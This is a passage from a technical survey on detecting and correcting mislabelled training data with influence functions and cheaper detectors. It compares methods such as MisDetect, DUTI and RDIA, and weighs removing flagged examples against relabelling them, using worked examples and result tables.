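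*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* is closer to the procedure described here, because its scores start from the model's mistakes. It kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s, which made about 1,190 of the 11,791 training labels wrong. It then trained a small convolutional network and averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images. At a threshold of 0.5, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070) and 0.40% of the correct ones (42), so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. The conclusion reports "over 90%" with under 1% false positives, perhaps at a lower threshold, but the results support the abstract's "nearly 90%".

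Two choices made this test easier than a real one. It used whichever of several networks the flipped labels harmed most clearly. Thresholds were also compared with knowledge of which labels had been flipped, whereas a developer would have to choose a threshold without knowing which labels were wrong.

The same method did much worse on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. In this test, 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were changed to negative, and the model was ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters. Mislabelled scans still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled scans had high scores too. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans were mislabelled, compared with all ten in the equivalent MNIST example. The paper describes three out of ten as better than chance, assuming that 20% of the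 scans were mislabelled, but at that rate ten scans drawn at random would include three or more mislabelled ones about a third of the time. Since only positive labels were changed, the true rate was lower, perhaps nearer 10%, which would reduce that chance to about 7%.

The paper suggests that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that computing the Hessian for only the last layer may have been too crude. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which fits the earlier point that an example can be harmful without being mislabelled. Any errors in CheXpert's original labels would also have counted as false alarms, as they do in every test of this kind.

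### What cheaper detectors can do

Training loss costs almost nothing to collect, because training computes it anyway. It is also closely related to self-influence. In logistic regression, if *p* is the probability that the model gives to an example's label, the loss is −log *p* and the size of the self-influence is

(1 − *p*)² × xᵀH⁻¹x.

The factor (1 − *p*)² increases with the loss. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x, known as leverage, is large when the input *x* is unlike the rest of the training data. If all inputs have similar leverage, loss and self-influence rank the examples in nearly the same order. Self-influence can beat loss at finding wrong labels only when those labels tend to fall on inputs with high leverage, or when high leverage has let the model fit them closely and so kept their loss low.

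The corrupt point (4, −4) appears twice in the five-point dataset from the previous section. The two copies have so much leverage that they pull the fitted line towards themselves, which reduces their own errors to 2.43. The correct points (3, 3) and (2, 2) have larger errors, 4.17 and 2.78, so someone checking labels in order of decreasing loss would check two good labels before reaching a bad one. Ranking by self-influence puts the corrupt copies second, and ranking by influence on the trusted item puts them first.

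Loss has a bigger problem in large networks, which eventually fit the wrong labels too. Several detectors get around this by measuring loss early. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, explain why wrong labels are slower to learn: correct examples of a class pull the parameters in similar directions and dominate the average gradient, so their losses fall first. MisDetect uses this as follows:

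1. Train for three passes over the data. Put the examples with the highest loss in a "dirty pool" and those with the lowest loss in a "clean pool".
2. Train a model on the clean pool and estimate how much adding each suspect would shift its parameters. Mark the suspects with the largest effect as mislabelled and remove them from training.
3. Repeat until the distribution of losses suggests that the network has begun to fit wrong labels, which took about 15 passes on average.
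4. Train a separate classifier on the examples marked clean or mislabelled, and use it to decide the rest.

The method needs no trusted set, but the developer must know roughly what share of the labels is wrong. Deng and his co-authors compared it with other detectors on 15 datasets, after randomly altering labels in 12 of them. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged examples that are errors, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

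| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Nearest neighbours | Early loss, one pass of detection | Cleanlab | Co-teaching | MisDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Heart disease records, 30% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Forest cover types, 40% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

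Cleanlab is a software library built on confident learning, which estimates how often examples of each true class carry each possible label. It compares the given labels with a model's predicted probabilities, using a separate threshold for each class because the model may be generally less sure about some classes than others. An image labelled "dog" counts as a probable cat if the model's probability for "cat" is at least as high as its average for images labelled "cat". Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from.

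MisDetect contains an influence step, so its results give some idea of how much influence adds to detection by early loss. On a census dataset, the influence check raised F1 by about 3%, mostly by unflagging difficult but correctly labelled examples. The final classifier raised it by another 7.6%. Most of the performance therefore came from the losses rather than influence.

Deng and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of training on all the data and estimating the effect of deleting each suspect. This did worse on the three datasets they tested. They attribute this to scores being less reliable when the model has learned the wrong labels than when it has never seen them. If that is right, it is a concern for the repeated procedure, because its first round scores every example with a model trained on all the errors.

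Outlier-gradient methods are intermediate between loss and influence methods. They look for training examples whose gradients are unlike the others, without using the Hessian. Isolated wrong labels should stand out because they pull the parameters in unusual directions, but a large group of examples with the same error may be missed because their gradients resemble one another.

That weakness applies to all detectors that use only the training set. In the earlier loan example, a model would learn the lenders' pattern early and give the wrong labels a low loss. Influence scores based on errors on a trusted set are most likely to help in such cases, but the studies above don't test this against early loss. The comparisons with a loss baseline used random errors, and the 4-and-9 experiment, where all the errors ran in one direction, reported no loss baseline.

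### Do the scores predict what retraining does?

An influence score also predicts the effect of deleting a training example and retraining, and Koh and Liang tested that prediction. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86. But that correlation covers only the 100 training images with the largest scores for one test image, where the effects are easiest to measure. Koh and Liang also continued training the network from its existing parameters instead of starting again.

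Later tests were less encouraging. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions in deep learning "fragile" in 2020. In their experiments, how well the scores matched retraining depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the method for approximating the inverse Hessian and the choice of test example.

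Bae and his co-authors wanted to know where the mismatch came from, and split it into five parts:

- Retraining normally starts from fresh parameters, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- Damping the Hessian acts as a penalty on moving far.
- The network usually hasn't finished training, so further training changes it even if the data stay the same.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
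- Software only approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

The straight-line approximation and the numerical error turned out to be small. Most of the mismatch came from the other three, which the authors regard as differences in the question and not as errors in the answer. They wrote down a question that the scores do answer and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It asks for the parameters θ that minimise

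(1/n) Σ D(new prediction on xᵢ, current prediction on xᵢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where D measures the mismatch between two predictions and θˢ stands for the trained parameters. In words, the network gives up its fit to one example *z* while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they are now.

The next table gives the correlation between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

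| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, all of randomly chosen examples, so the individual retraining figures are noisy. Random examples also have much smaller effects than the top-ranked ones that Koh and Liang tested. Even so, the two retraining columns don't suggest that influence scores reliably predict the effects of retraining. The scores match the new function well, though less well for the order of the examples than for the sizes of the effects (the rank correlation for LeNet was 0.52).

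Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions remain useful for finding mislabelled examples. However, these functions estimate an example's effect while keeping the model's current predictions, which is narrower than what a developer running a repair loop would like to know. For squared error and cross-entropy, keeping those predictions is equivalent to training on the model's own outputs in place of the labels. If the outputs already reflect other wrong labels, the calculation preserves them, whereas retraining on a corrected dataset would let them change.

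### Why predictions fade, and a shorter repair

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found that the length of retraining matters too. They continued training a partly trained network twice, once with extra weight on 16 training examples and once without. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices, so any difference came from the extra weight. The gap between the two runs' parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken, and a linear estimate of the effect is accurate only while that gap is small.

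To see how quickly the predictions failed, they continued training two classifiers while slightly reducing the weight of one training example at a time. One was BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. The other was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For BERT, influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then hovered around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

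TracIn has a related flaw. It adds up the contributions of separate training steps as if they were independent, but changing one step alters the parameters that every later step starts from. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term that accounts for this effect.

Their remedy is to use the scores only over the short stretch of training where the scores work. When the model misclassifies an item, they retrieve the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, relabel them with the item's correct label, and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. The baseline did the same with random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction. Selecting examples by influence beat the baseline by a wide margin on the film reviews. On CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps.

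An alternative is to leave the labels unchanged and fine-tune on the 50 examples that most oppose the wrong prediction. This worked on the reviews but not on CIFAR-10, where only 54% of those examples belonged to the right class. An example that opposes the wrong answer usually supports the right one when there are only two classes, but CIFAR-10 has ten, so the example may support any of the other nine.

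This method repairs a prediction by changing the labels of the supporting examples, whether or not those labels were wrong. A developer who kept the new labels for the next full training run could therefore be adding errors to the dataset.

### Scores that change with the seed

Schioppa and his co-authors kept the randomness of training fixed, which developers seldom do. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) varied it in *f-INE*. They trained a network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 in the training order between runs. The first image's influence scores changed a great deal with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, which estimates influence from compressed gradients. Across several random seeds, the sets of examples that these methods picked out had little overlap.

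Averaging over several runs can help, but it can hide how often removing an example improves the model. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine, so the average gain is the same. A developer who plans to retrain once should remove the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best may prefer to remove the second.

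The paper's own method, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test. During a single training run, it repeatedly measures how well the gradient on a chosen test example lines up with the gradients of random batches, with and without the training example being scored. The easier it is to tell the two sets of measurements apart, the higher the score. These scores were much more consistent from seed to seed.

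Better consistency hardly improved detection, though. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, f-INE's recall (the share of errors found) was on average only 0.05% better than TracIn's. It was 3.83% better than that of influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK's. One plausible reason is that a long list can contain a similar number of errors in every run even if its order changes. A loop that alters only 20 examples per round is more sensitive to changes in order, because a different seed could give it a different 20.

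### Ranking and predicting are separate claims

Whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining is a separate question from whether they rank wrong labels high. Bae and colleagues note that researchers often fell back on testing how well the scores detect wrong labels because the scores matched retraining so poorly. Success in those tests is evidence only that the scores rank wrong labels high.

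Exact leave-one-out retraining was consistently among the weakest detectors in the tree experiments, even though it measures the effect of each deletion instead of estimating it. Good ranking therefore does not depend on good prediction of these effects. Brophy and colleagues found that leave-one-out retraining correctly identified the single example with the largest effect on a prediction, but that removing its top two examples changed the loss less, on average, than removing the top one alone. Deleting one example can alter how the trees split the data, and this change is little evidence about the example's label. Methods that kept the tree structure fixed excluded this change and chose better groups.

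Influence scores can also find bad examples when they predict the results of retraining only moderately well. Zhu and Cangelosi retrained on 100 random halves of the training data and compared the results with predictions made by adding up influence scores. The average rank correlation was 0.50 on MNIST and 0.43 on a dataset of food photographs. Yet 16 of the 20 MNIST images ranked highest by the same kind of score were bad or doubtful. This can happen because the score includes the training example's own gradient, which is large when the label and the model's prediction disagree.

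If a person checks the highest-ranked examples, a repair loop only needs influence scores that rank examples well. It also needs accurate predictions if the software picks a replacement label by its predicted benefit. Chef picks labels this way, but it trains logistic regression on fixed features, the kind of model for which the predictions are most accurate. A developer who applied the same rule to a deep network trained from scratch would have much less reason to trust it.

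## What should happen to a flagged example: removal, a new label or human review?

Some of the examples that a ranking flags will have correct labels. The developer can remove a flagged example, give it less weight in training, give it a soft label (one that splits the example between classes, such as 30% "dog" and 70% "cat"), replace its label outright, or ask a person to review it. These options differ mostly in how much harm they do when an example was flagged by mistake.

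If there are two classes and the model is undecided about an input, we can count how far one training example moves the model towards the right answer as +1 if the example's label is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

| Action | Pull if the old label was right | Pull if the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | +1 | −1 |
| Halve its weight | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, 70% on the other class | −0.4 | +0.4 |
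| Swap the label | −1 | +1 |
| Ask a person, who answers correctly | +1 | +1 |

If a flag is mistaken, dropping the example removes a correct label, and swapping the label also adds a wrong one. A crude count therefore scores the harm as one unit for dropping and two for swapping. On this count, swapping has the best average result of the automatic actions when more than half of the flags are right, and doing nothing is best when fewer than half are. Dropping never has the best average, but it limits the damage for a developer who doesn't know how accurate the flags are.

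With more than two classes, a mislabelled example can be given another wrong label. Let *P* be the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and *r* the share of those wrong labels that are replaced with the true one. Relabelling every flagged example corrects a share *Pr* of the flagged labels and makes a share 1 − *P* wrong, so it reduces the number of wrong labels only if *Pr* > 1 − *P*. *P* must therefore exceed 50% if *r* is 100%, and 67% if *r* is 50%. For the misclassified chest X-ray in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, only three of the ten most harmful training scans were mislabelled, so swapping all ten labels would have corrected three and made seven wrong.

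### How often is the new label right?

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, tested a relabelling rule that tries every class and keeps the one with the best estimated effect on the trusted set. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling mistakes, standard influence functions chose the true class only 5–19% of the time, depending on the set of labels, while guessing would score 10%. TracIn chose it 37–53% of the time. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, standard influence functions scored 0.3% and TracIn 20%. Using the best training checkpoint instead of the final model raised the score of standard influence functions on CIFAR-10N to 31–76%.

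Their own method did far better, at 86–95% and 71%. It first tunes the model on the trusted set until small parameter changes hardly affect the loss there, then scores the training examples with a modified formula. The score depends on the size of the gradient a candidate label would produce, which is usually smallest for the class the tuned model already predicts. The method may therefore come close to relabelling each image with the prediction of a model tuned on clean data. That simpler rule would have been a useful baseline, but the relabelling comparison includes only influence methods.

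Li and colleagues propose new labels without a trusted set. They take the gradient of each training example, ignore its size, and find the other class whose average gradient pattern it most resembles. If the example fits that class better once relabelled, they flag it. On the noisiest human labels, 94–98% of the flagged labels were wrong. Across 19 settings, the proposed class was correct for 39–93% of the wrong labels (median 73%).

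With *P* at 0.94 and *r* at 0.39, relabelling would still leave far fewer wrong labels than before. But it would give 57% of the flagged examples a different wrong label, whereas removal would eliminate those examples.

### When removal helps

Brodley and Friedl made the classic case for removal in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They trained several classifiers on part of the data and used them to filter the rest. In their earlier experiments, removing mislabelled examples had improved accuracy when less than 40% of the labels were wrong. They were concerned about discarding rare but correctly labelled examples, and left that problem to future work.

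Li and colleagues ran much larger tests. They removed the flagged examples and retrained with the same settings and random seed, which raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points either way. On clean datasets, their method removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points. So removing wrongly flagged examples did little harm there, partly because there were few of them.

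*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested removal and relabelling with less accurate flags, using a model that predicts which apps Google will take down. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen app that was taken down above a randomly chosen one that survived. Dropping the apps in the overlap between the flagged groups lowered AUC by only 0.0003, from about 0.79. Dropping a larger group, flagged for inconsistent predictions, lowered it by 0.023. The study attributes this larger drop to the loss of difficult cases that the model needed to place its decision boundary. Swapping the labels in the overlap didn't help either. However, the test labels were collected the same way as the training labels, so a model that had learned better labels could have scored lower.

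Downweighting is a compromise between removing a flagged example and leaving it unchanged. *Reducing the Effects of Detrimental Instances* (2014) makes two passes over the data. The first estimates the probability that each label is right, and the second trains with those probabilities as weights. A difficult but correctly labelled example therefore keeps some of its effect on the model.

All these actions normally require retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest using less computation by adjusting the trained model with a single Newton step, as if the developer had removed or relabelled the example, but they leave both versions to future work.

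### DUTI: the smallest set of label changes

Zhang, Zhu and Wright's search for label fixes, which the first section introduced through the blurred digits, chooses the suspects and their new labels together. They call it DUTI, for "Debugging Using Trusted Items". It looks for a complete new set of training labels that meets two conditions:

- A model trained on the new labels predicts every trusted label correctly.
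- The same model also predicts the new training labels.

DUTI looks for the set of training labels closest to the originals such that a model retrained on them predicts both the trusted items and the new training labels correctly. The second condition rules out fixes that correct a trusted item by giving a few training examples odd labels that the retrained model does not predict.

Checking every possibility is hopeless. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to label 400 images with ten classes, and each would need its own training run. Zhang and colleagues therefore turn the labels into continuous quantities. Each training example *i* gets a soft label δᵢ, whose entries δᵢⱼ are the shares assigned to each class *j* and sum to 1. With *m* trusted items and *n* training examples, DUTI minimises

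(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ L(vᵢ, θ) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢⱼ L((xᵢ, j), θ) + (γ/n) Σᵢ (1 − δᵢ,ᵧᵢ),

where δᵢ,ᵧᵢ is the share left on the original label yᵢ, and θ stands for the parameters that result from training on the soft labels. The first term is the loss on the trusted items, each weighted by the expert's confidence cᵢ. The second measures how badly the model fits its own new labels. The third charges a price γ for moving away from the old ones.

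This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating any choice of labels means solving a training problem inside it. DUTI requires a model whose training loss has a single minimum, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. At that minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating this condition shows how the parameters move when a label changes:

∂θ/∂δᵢⱼ = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L((xᵢ, j), θ).

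The software can then adjust all the labels by gradient descent, solving the training problem again as they change.

Influence functions appear as the first step of this search. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss on a trusted item *v* with respect to δᵢⱼ is

−(1/n) ∇L(v, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L((xᵢ, j), θ) = I((xᵢ, j), v)/n,

which is the influence score of example *i* with candidate label *j*, divided by *n*. An influence method computes these slopes once, at the original labels, and ranks the examples by them. DUTI recomputes the slopes as the labels move and adds the other two terms.

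To produce a list of a chosen length, DUTI starts with γ just low enough for the first label to move and then halves it repeatedly. It adds each newly changed example to the end of the list and stops when the list exceeds the number an expert has agreed to check.

### What DUTI found

On the 400 blurred-digit labels, of which 133 were wrong, DUTI was only slightly better than influence functions at finding the wrong ones, but clearly better at proposing the right digit. With 160 trusted images, it recovered more than half of the true labels in fewer than 200 attempts.

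That is useful to an expert who checks each suggestion, but much less useful to software that accepts them all. Suppose the list has 200 entries and 67 of the suggested labels are right. Every entry changes a label, so the other 133 examples end up with wrong labels, whatever labels they had before. The dataset would then have at least as many wrong labels as it did at the start. A shorter list from the top of the ranking would presumably do better.

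A test on a sine curve shows more clearly how DUTI differs from influence functions. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from two periods of a sine wave and flipped the second peak, which made 24 labels wrong. They placed three trusted points near one side of the flipped peak. DUTI's top 25 suspects included points throughout the peak, and its suggested labels closely followed the true curve. Influence functions flagged only points close to the trusted ones and missed half the errors.

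The model in this test predicts each value mostly from nearby training points, so distant labels have almost no influence on the trusted predictions. But once DUTI changes the labels near the trusted points, the fitted curve bends and no longer fits the neighbouring labels as well. The second term then favours changing those labels too, and the correction spreads across the peak. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smoothness of the suggested values to this term, which probably also explains the wider reach of the corrections. This reach is an advantage against systematic noise, though the same mechanism could spread a bad correction.

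DUTI also beat influence functions on the loan data from the first section and on an income dataset, where a reference classifier trained only on men disagreed with 218 of 1,000 labels. Each test used trusted labels for 40 people. DUTI needs trusted items that expose the error, and the original version could handle only a few thousand training examples.

### Applying the suggestions automatically

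In *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*, Xiang, Ye and colleagues adapted DUTI to larger datasets. They estimated that the original would take over 100 hours just to invert its matrix for 10,000 digits. Their tool, DataDebugger, uses a simpler classifier and fewer features, and changes labels in groups. An expert checks some training examples, which become the trusted items, and the software then changes other labels automatically.

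The next table shows the results on 10,000 MNIST digits with 300 trusted items. The number of correct labels made wrong is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Wrong labels at the start | Labels changed by software | Changed to the true label | Right labels spoiled | Wrong labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 875 | 573 | 112 | 511 |
| 2,000 | 1,749 | 1,389 | 220 | 773 |
| 3,000 | 2,836 | 2,326 | 284 | 867 |
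| 4,000 | 3,914 | 3,132 | 322 | 1,074 |

The dataset improved every time. We can also calculate from the counts what would have happened if the software had dropped the same images instead of relabelling them. In the first row, it changed 190 wrong labels to other wrong labels. Dropping all 875 images would have left 209 wrong labels among 9,125 images, or 2.3%, compared with 5.1% after relabelling. In the last row, dropping the images would have left 4.8% of labels wrong, compared with 10.7% after relabelling, but the developer would have lost 39% of the images. We can't tell from these counts whether the cleaner dataset left by removal would train a better model than the larger one kept by relabelling.

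Human judgement also helped in choosing the trusted items. In a test with only one expert, label accuracy on 37,497 clothing photographs from shopping websites started at 61.7%. It rose to 75.0% when the expert used the tool's map of the data to choose many of the 306 trusted items, and to 72.4% when software chose them all.

### RDIA: the argument that relabelling beats removal

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, claim to prove that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than removing them. Their method, RDIA, has four steps:

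1. Train a model on the original training set.
2. Add up each training example's influence on the trusted set, and mark the example as harmful if the total exceeds a threshold α.
3. Give each harmful example a new label by formula.
4. Retrain on the altered training set.

The argument is easiest to follow with two classes. Take an example *z* with label 1, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss on *z* is −log *p*, and swapping the label changes it to −log(1 − *p*). The gradients of these two losses are −∇p/p and ∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

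∇p/(1 − p) + ∇p/p = ∇p/(p(1 − p)) = −∇L(z)/(1 − p).

The swap therefore changes the gradient in the same direction as deleting *z*, which removes ∇L(z), but by 1/(1 − *p*) times as much. To first order, the same is true of the trusted loss. Deletion changes it by −I(z, v)/n, and a swap changes it by

−I(z, v)/(n(1 − p)).

For an example labelled 0, the factor is 1/*p*, where *p* is still the probability of label 1. Both factors are greater than 1, so if deleting an example would lower the trusted loss, swapping its label should lower it further. At *p* = 0.5, the estimated benefit of swapping is twice that of deleting. At *p* = 0.99, it is 100 times as large for an example labelled 1. When the model already fits a label closely, the example contributes little to training, so deleting it changes little, but swapping its label creates a large error for the model to learn from.

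With *K* classes, RDIA needs a new label that has the same effect on the loss. If φₖ is the model's probability for class *k* and *m* is the old class, the new label has a 0 for class *m* and

log(1 − φₘ) / ((K − 1) log φₖ)

for every other class. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the old label is the first class. The new label is then (0, 0.38, 0.20), and its cross-entropy loss is −log 0.4, exactly as in the two-class case. The entries don't have to sum to 1, and with ten classes none can exceed one ninth. The new label amounts to "not the old class" and gives only a faint indication of which class would be right.

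### Where the proof stops applying

The proof treats each change as infinitesimally small and assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. Neither assumption holds when a developer changes many whole labels at once.

For example, a model with no inputs learns only the share of positive labels. If its training set has 60 positives and 40 negatives, it predicts a positive with probability 0.6. Suppose half of the trusted items are positive. All 60 positive training examples are then harmful, because giving any of them less weight would move the prediction towards 0.5. By the summed influence estimates, dropping all 60 would lower the trusted loss by 0.10, and swapping their labels would lower it by 0.25.

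The loss can fall by at most 0.02, when the prediction reaches the ideal value of 0.5. Swapping ten labels or dropping 20 examples would achieve this, so the two repairs are equally good if the developer stops there. Dropping all 60 examples or swapping all their labels leaves only negative labels, so the model gives positives a probability of zero and the trusted loss becomes infinite. A threshold on the scores can't select only some of the 60, because they all have the same score.

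A further gap affects problems with more than two classes. The new label has the required loss, −log(1 − φₘ), when the software computes it. But if the label then stays fixed while the model trains, the gradient of the loss generally differs from the one in the proof. The result holds for a modified loss function, and a developer who stores the new labels in the dataset and trains normally isn't using it.

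So when I(z, v) > 0, it is reasonable to try a small change to the label, but relabelling every harmful example won't necessarily work better than removing them.

### RDIA's results

Kong and colleagues tested logistic regression on ten two-class datasets, using 30% of the training data as the trusted set. RDIA had the lowest test loss on nine of them, including one tie, and random relabelling did very slightly better on the tenth. On three of the ten, RDIA lowered the loss by less than 0.002, or not at all, compared with training on the uncleaned data. The table gives some of the other results, along with two for neural networks. "Resampling" means UIDS, an earlier method that keeps or drops examples at random with probabilities based on their influence.

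| Data and model | No cleaning | Remove harmful examples | Resampling | RDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.0914 | 0.0731 | 0.0786 | 0.0649 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.5068 | 0.4920 |
| Cats and dogs, logistic regression | 0.5952 | 0.5946 | 0.5845 | 0.5806 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.1534 | 1.2631 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional network | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.7910 | 0.6052 |

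On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small, old network, RDIA did worse than no cleaning. Kong and colleagues attribute this to LeNet classifying the images so poorly that its influence scores couldn't identify the harmful ones. The large improvement with the bigger network fits this explanation, but it would also fit several others. The result also shows that relabelling can do much more damage than removal when the flags are unreliable. Removing the flagged examples raised LeNet's loss by 0.008, while relabelling them with RDIA raised it by 0.099.

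These results measure loss, which can fall because a model becomes less overconfident, even if it makes just as many mistakes. And a developer who has trusted data amounting to 30% of the training set could simply train on the trusted data.

RDIA has a clearer advantage when many labels are wrong. Kong and colleagues flipped up to 80% of the labels in several datasets. With logistic regression, the test loss of the other methods rose with the noise, while RDIA's stayed roughly level. When 80% of binary labels are wrong, removing the mislabelled examples discards most of the data, whereas swapping their labels corrects them. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, RDIA's loss also rose with the noise, which the paper attributes to inaccurate influence estimates.

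Much of the benefit may come from the relabelling formula rather than from influence scores. A variant called RDIA-LS doesn't use influence scores. It picks out high-loss examples during training and applies the modified loss to them. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 82.9% accuracy, against 79.4% for co-teaching. It identified suspect examples in under a second, while computing influence scores for the same network took seven to nine hours.

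### Is a label that lowers the loss a repair?

The datasets behind the table had no planted errors, so most of the labels that RDIA changed there were probably right. On clean images of the digits 1 and 7, for example, its best setting relabelled 71 of 11,684 training images. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that "our objective is not to find the truth labels of training samples". They consider a harmful example with a correct label "biased", and think relabelling it may still make the model more robust.

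Relabelling examples to lower the loss on a trusted set is reasonable if the developer wants one good model and will then discard the dataset. The trusted set represents the task, and the developer wants a lower loss on similar data. This kind of relabelling is a poor way to correct a dataset that people will keep. In the hospital example from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the records of three readmitted children worsened the prediction for another child, although those records were correct. If the trusted set contained enough cases that the model got wrong in this way, RDIA would relabel the three children as not readmitted. That might improve this model, but it would leave false records for later users and for the next round of retraining.

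Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) show in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that repairing a prediction by changing training labels can be weak evidence that those labels were wrong. For a given prediction, they estimate how far swapping each training label would move the predicted probability. They rank the training examples by this estimate and select from the top until the combined effect should be enough to reverse the prediction. Then they swap the selected labels and retrain to check. With logistic regression on loan records and four kinds of text, the method found a set of labels to swap for 61–100% of test items. Retraining reversed the prediction for 51–87% of those items.

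The lists often covered less than 2% of the training set. On clean loan data the average list had 67 entries, while the better of two removal methods needed 440. We would expect shorter lists from the factor 1/(1 − *p*), because each swap has a larger estimated effect than a deletion.

However, a shorter list isn't necessarily more accurate. When Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels and traced the resulting errors, the average relabelling list for loans contained 11.6 wrong labels and 22.9 right ones. That means 34% of its entries were mislabelled, hardly more than the roughly 30% expected in a random sample. The removal list was twice as long, but 63% of its entries were mislabelled. For hate-speech posts, 87% of the entries on the relabelling list were mislabelled, compared with 83% on the removal list.

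The same factor may explain the poor result on loans. It is largest when the model assigns a high probability to the given label, and such labels tend to be right. A rule that picks examples by the estimated benefit of relabelling them therefore favours examples whose labels are already plausible. RDIA at least selects examples by their ordinary influence scores before it changes any labels. A developer who wants to correct the dataset should probably do the same, and treat the predicted benefit of relabelling as weak evidence that the old label was wrong.

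### Using a person to choose the action

A human reviewer can reject a mistaken flag, which none of the automatic actions can. But reviewers cost more and also make mistakes, and a suggested label may sway them.

A developer who can't review every flagged example can check a random sample of 50 to choose between the automatic actions. The sample gives an estimate of *P*, usually to within about 14 percentage points, and a rougher one of *r*. If 45 of the 50 labels are wrong and 40 of the suggested replacements are right, relabelling the rest is probably the best choice. If 45 are wrong but only 10 of the replacements are right, removal makes more sense. If only 15 are wrong, as in the X-ray example, the developer should leave the remaining labels alone or have more of them reviewed. The estimate applies only to the list it came from, so each round of the loop needs a new sample.

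## What does repeating the process add?

A developer can correct 1,000 suspect labels and then retrain, or correct 100 at a time, retraining after each batch and rescoring the examples before the next. The second plan needs ten times as many training runs. Correcting more labels usually helps anyway, so an experiment can show what the extra runs add only if it varies the number of rounds and keeps the number of corrected labels constant, which few experiments do.

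### Why a second round could find more

Influence scores are accurate only for models close to the current one, and they ignore interactions between examples, so scores recomputed after a batch of corrections should be more accurate than the old ones.

A second round can also find an error that looked helpful in the first. Suppose we fit y = bx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) and (4, −4), where the last two labels should be 3 and 4. The trusted item is again (2, 2). The fitted slope is 0.23. The table shows the influence scores before and after a person corrects the fourth label.

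| Training point | Score in round one (slope 0.23) | Score in round two (slope 1.30) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| (2, 2) | −1.25 | −0.19 |
| (3, 6), corrupt | −6.50 | +1.01 |
| (4, −4), then (4, 4) | +8.07 | −0.77 |

In the first round, the label 6 raises the slope while the label −4 lowers it, so the label 6 counts as the most helpful. It would not have been on the first list of harmful examples under any budget. Once the −4 is gone, the slope is too high and the label 6 is the only harmful one.

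This works only because the person supplied the true label. Software that chose the fourth label to fit the trusted item exactly would have changed it to 1.75. The slope would then be 1, and there would be no error on the trusted item left to trace, even though two of the four labels would still be wrong.

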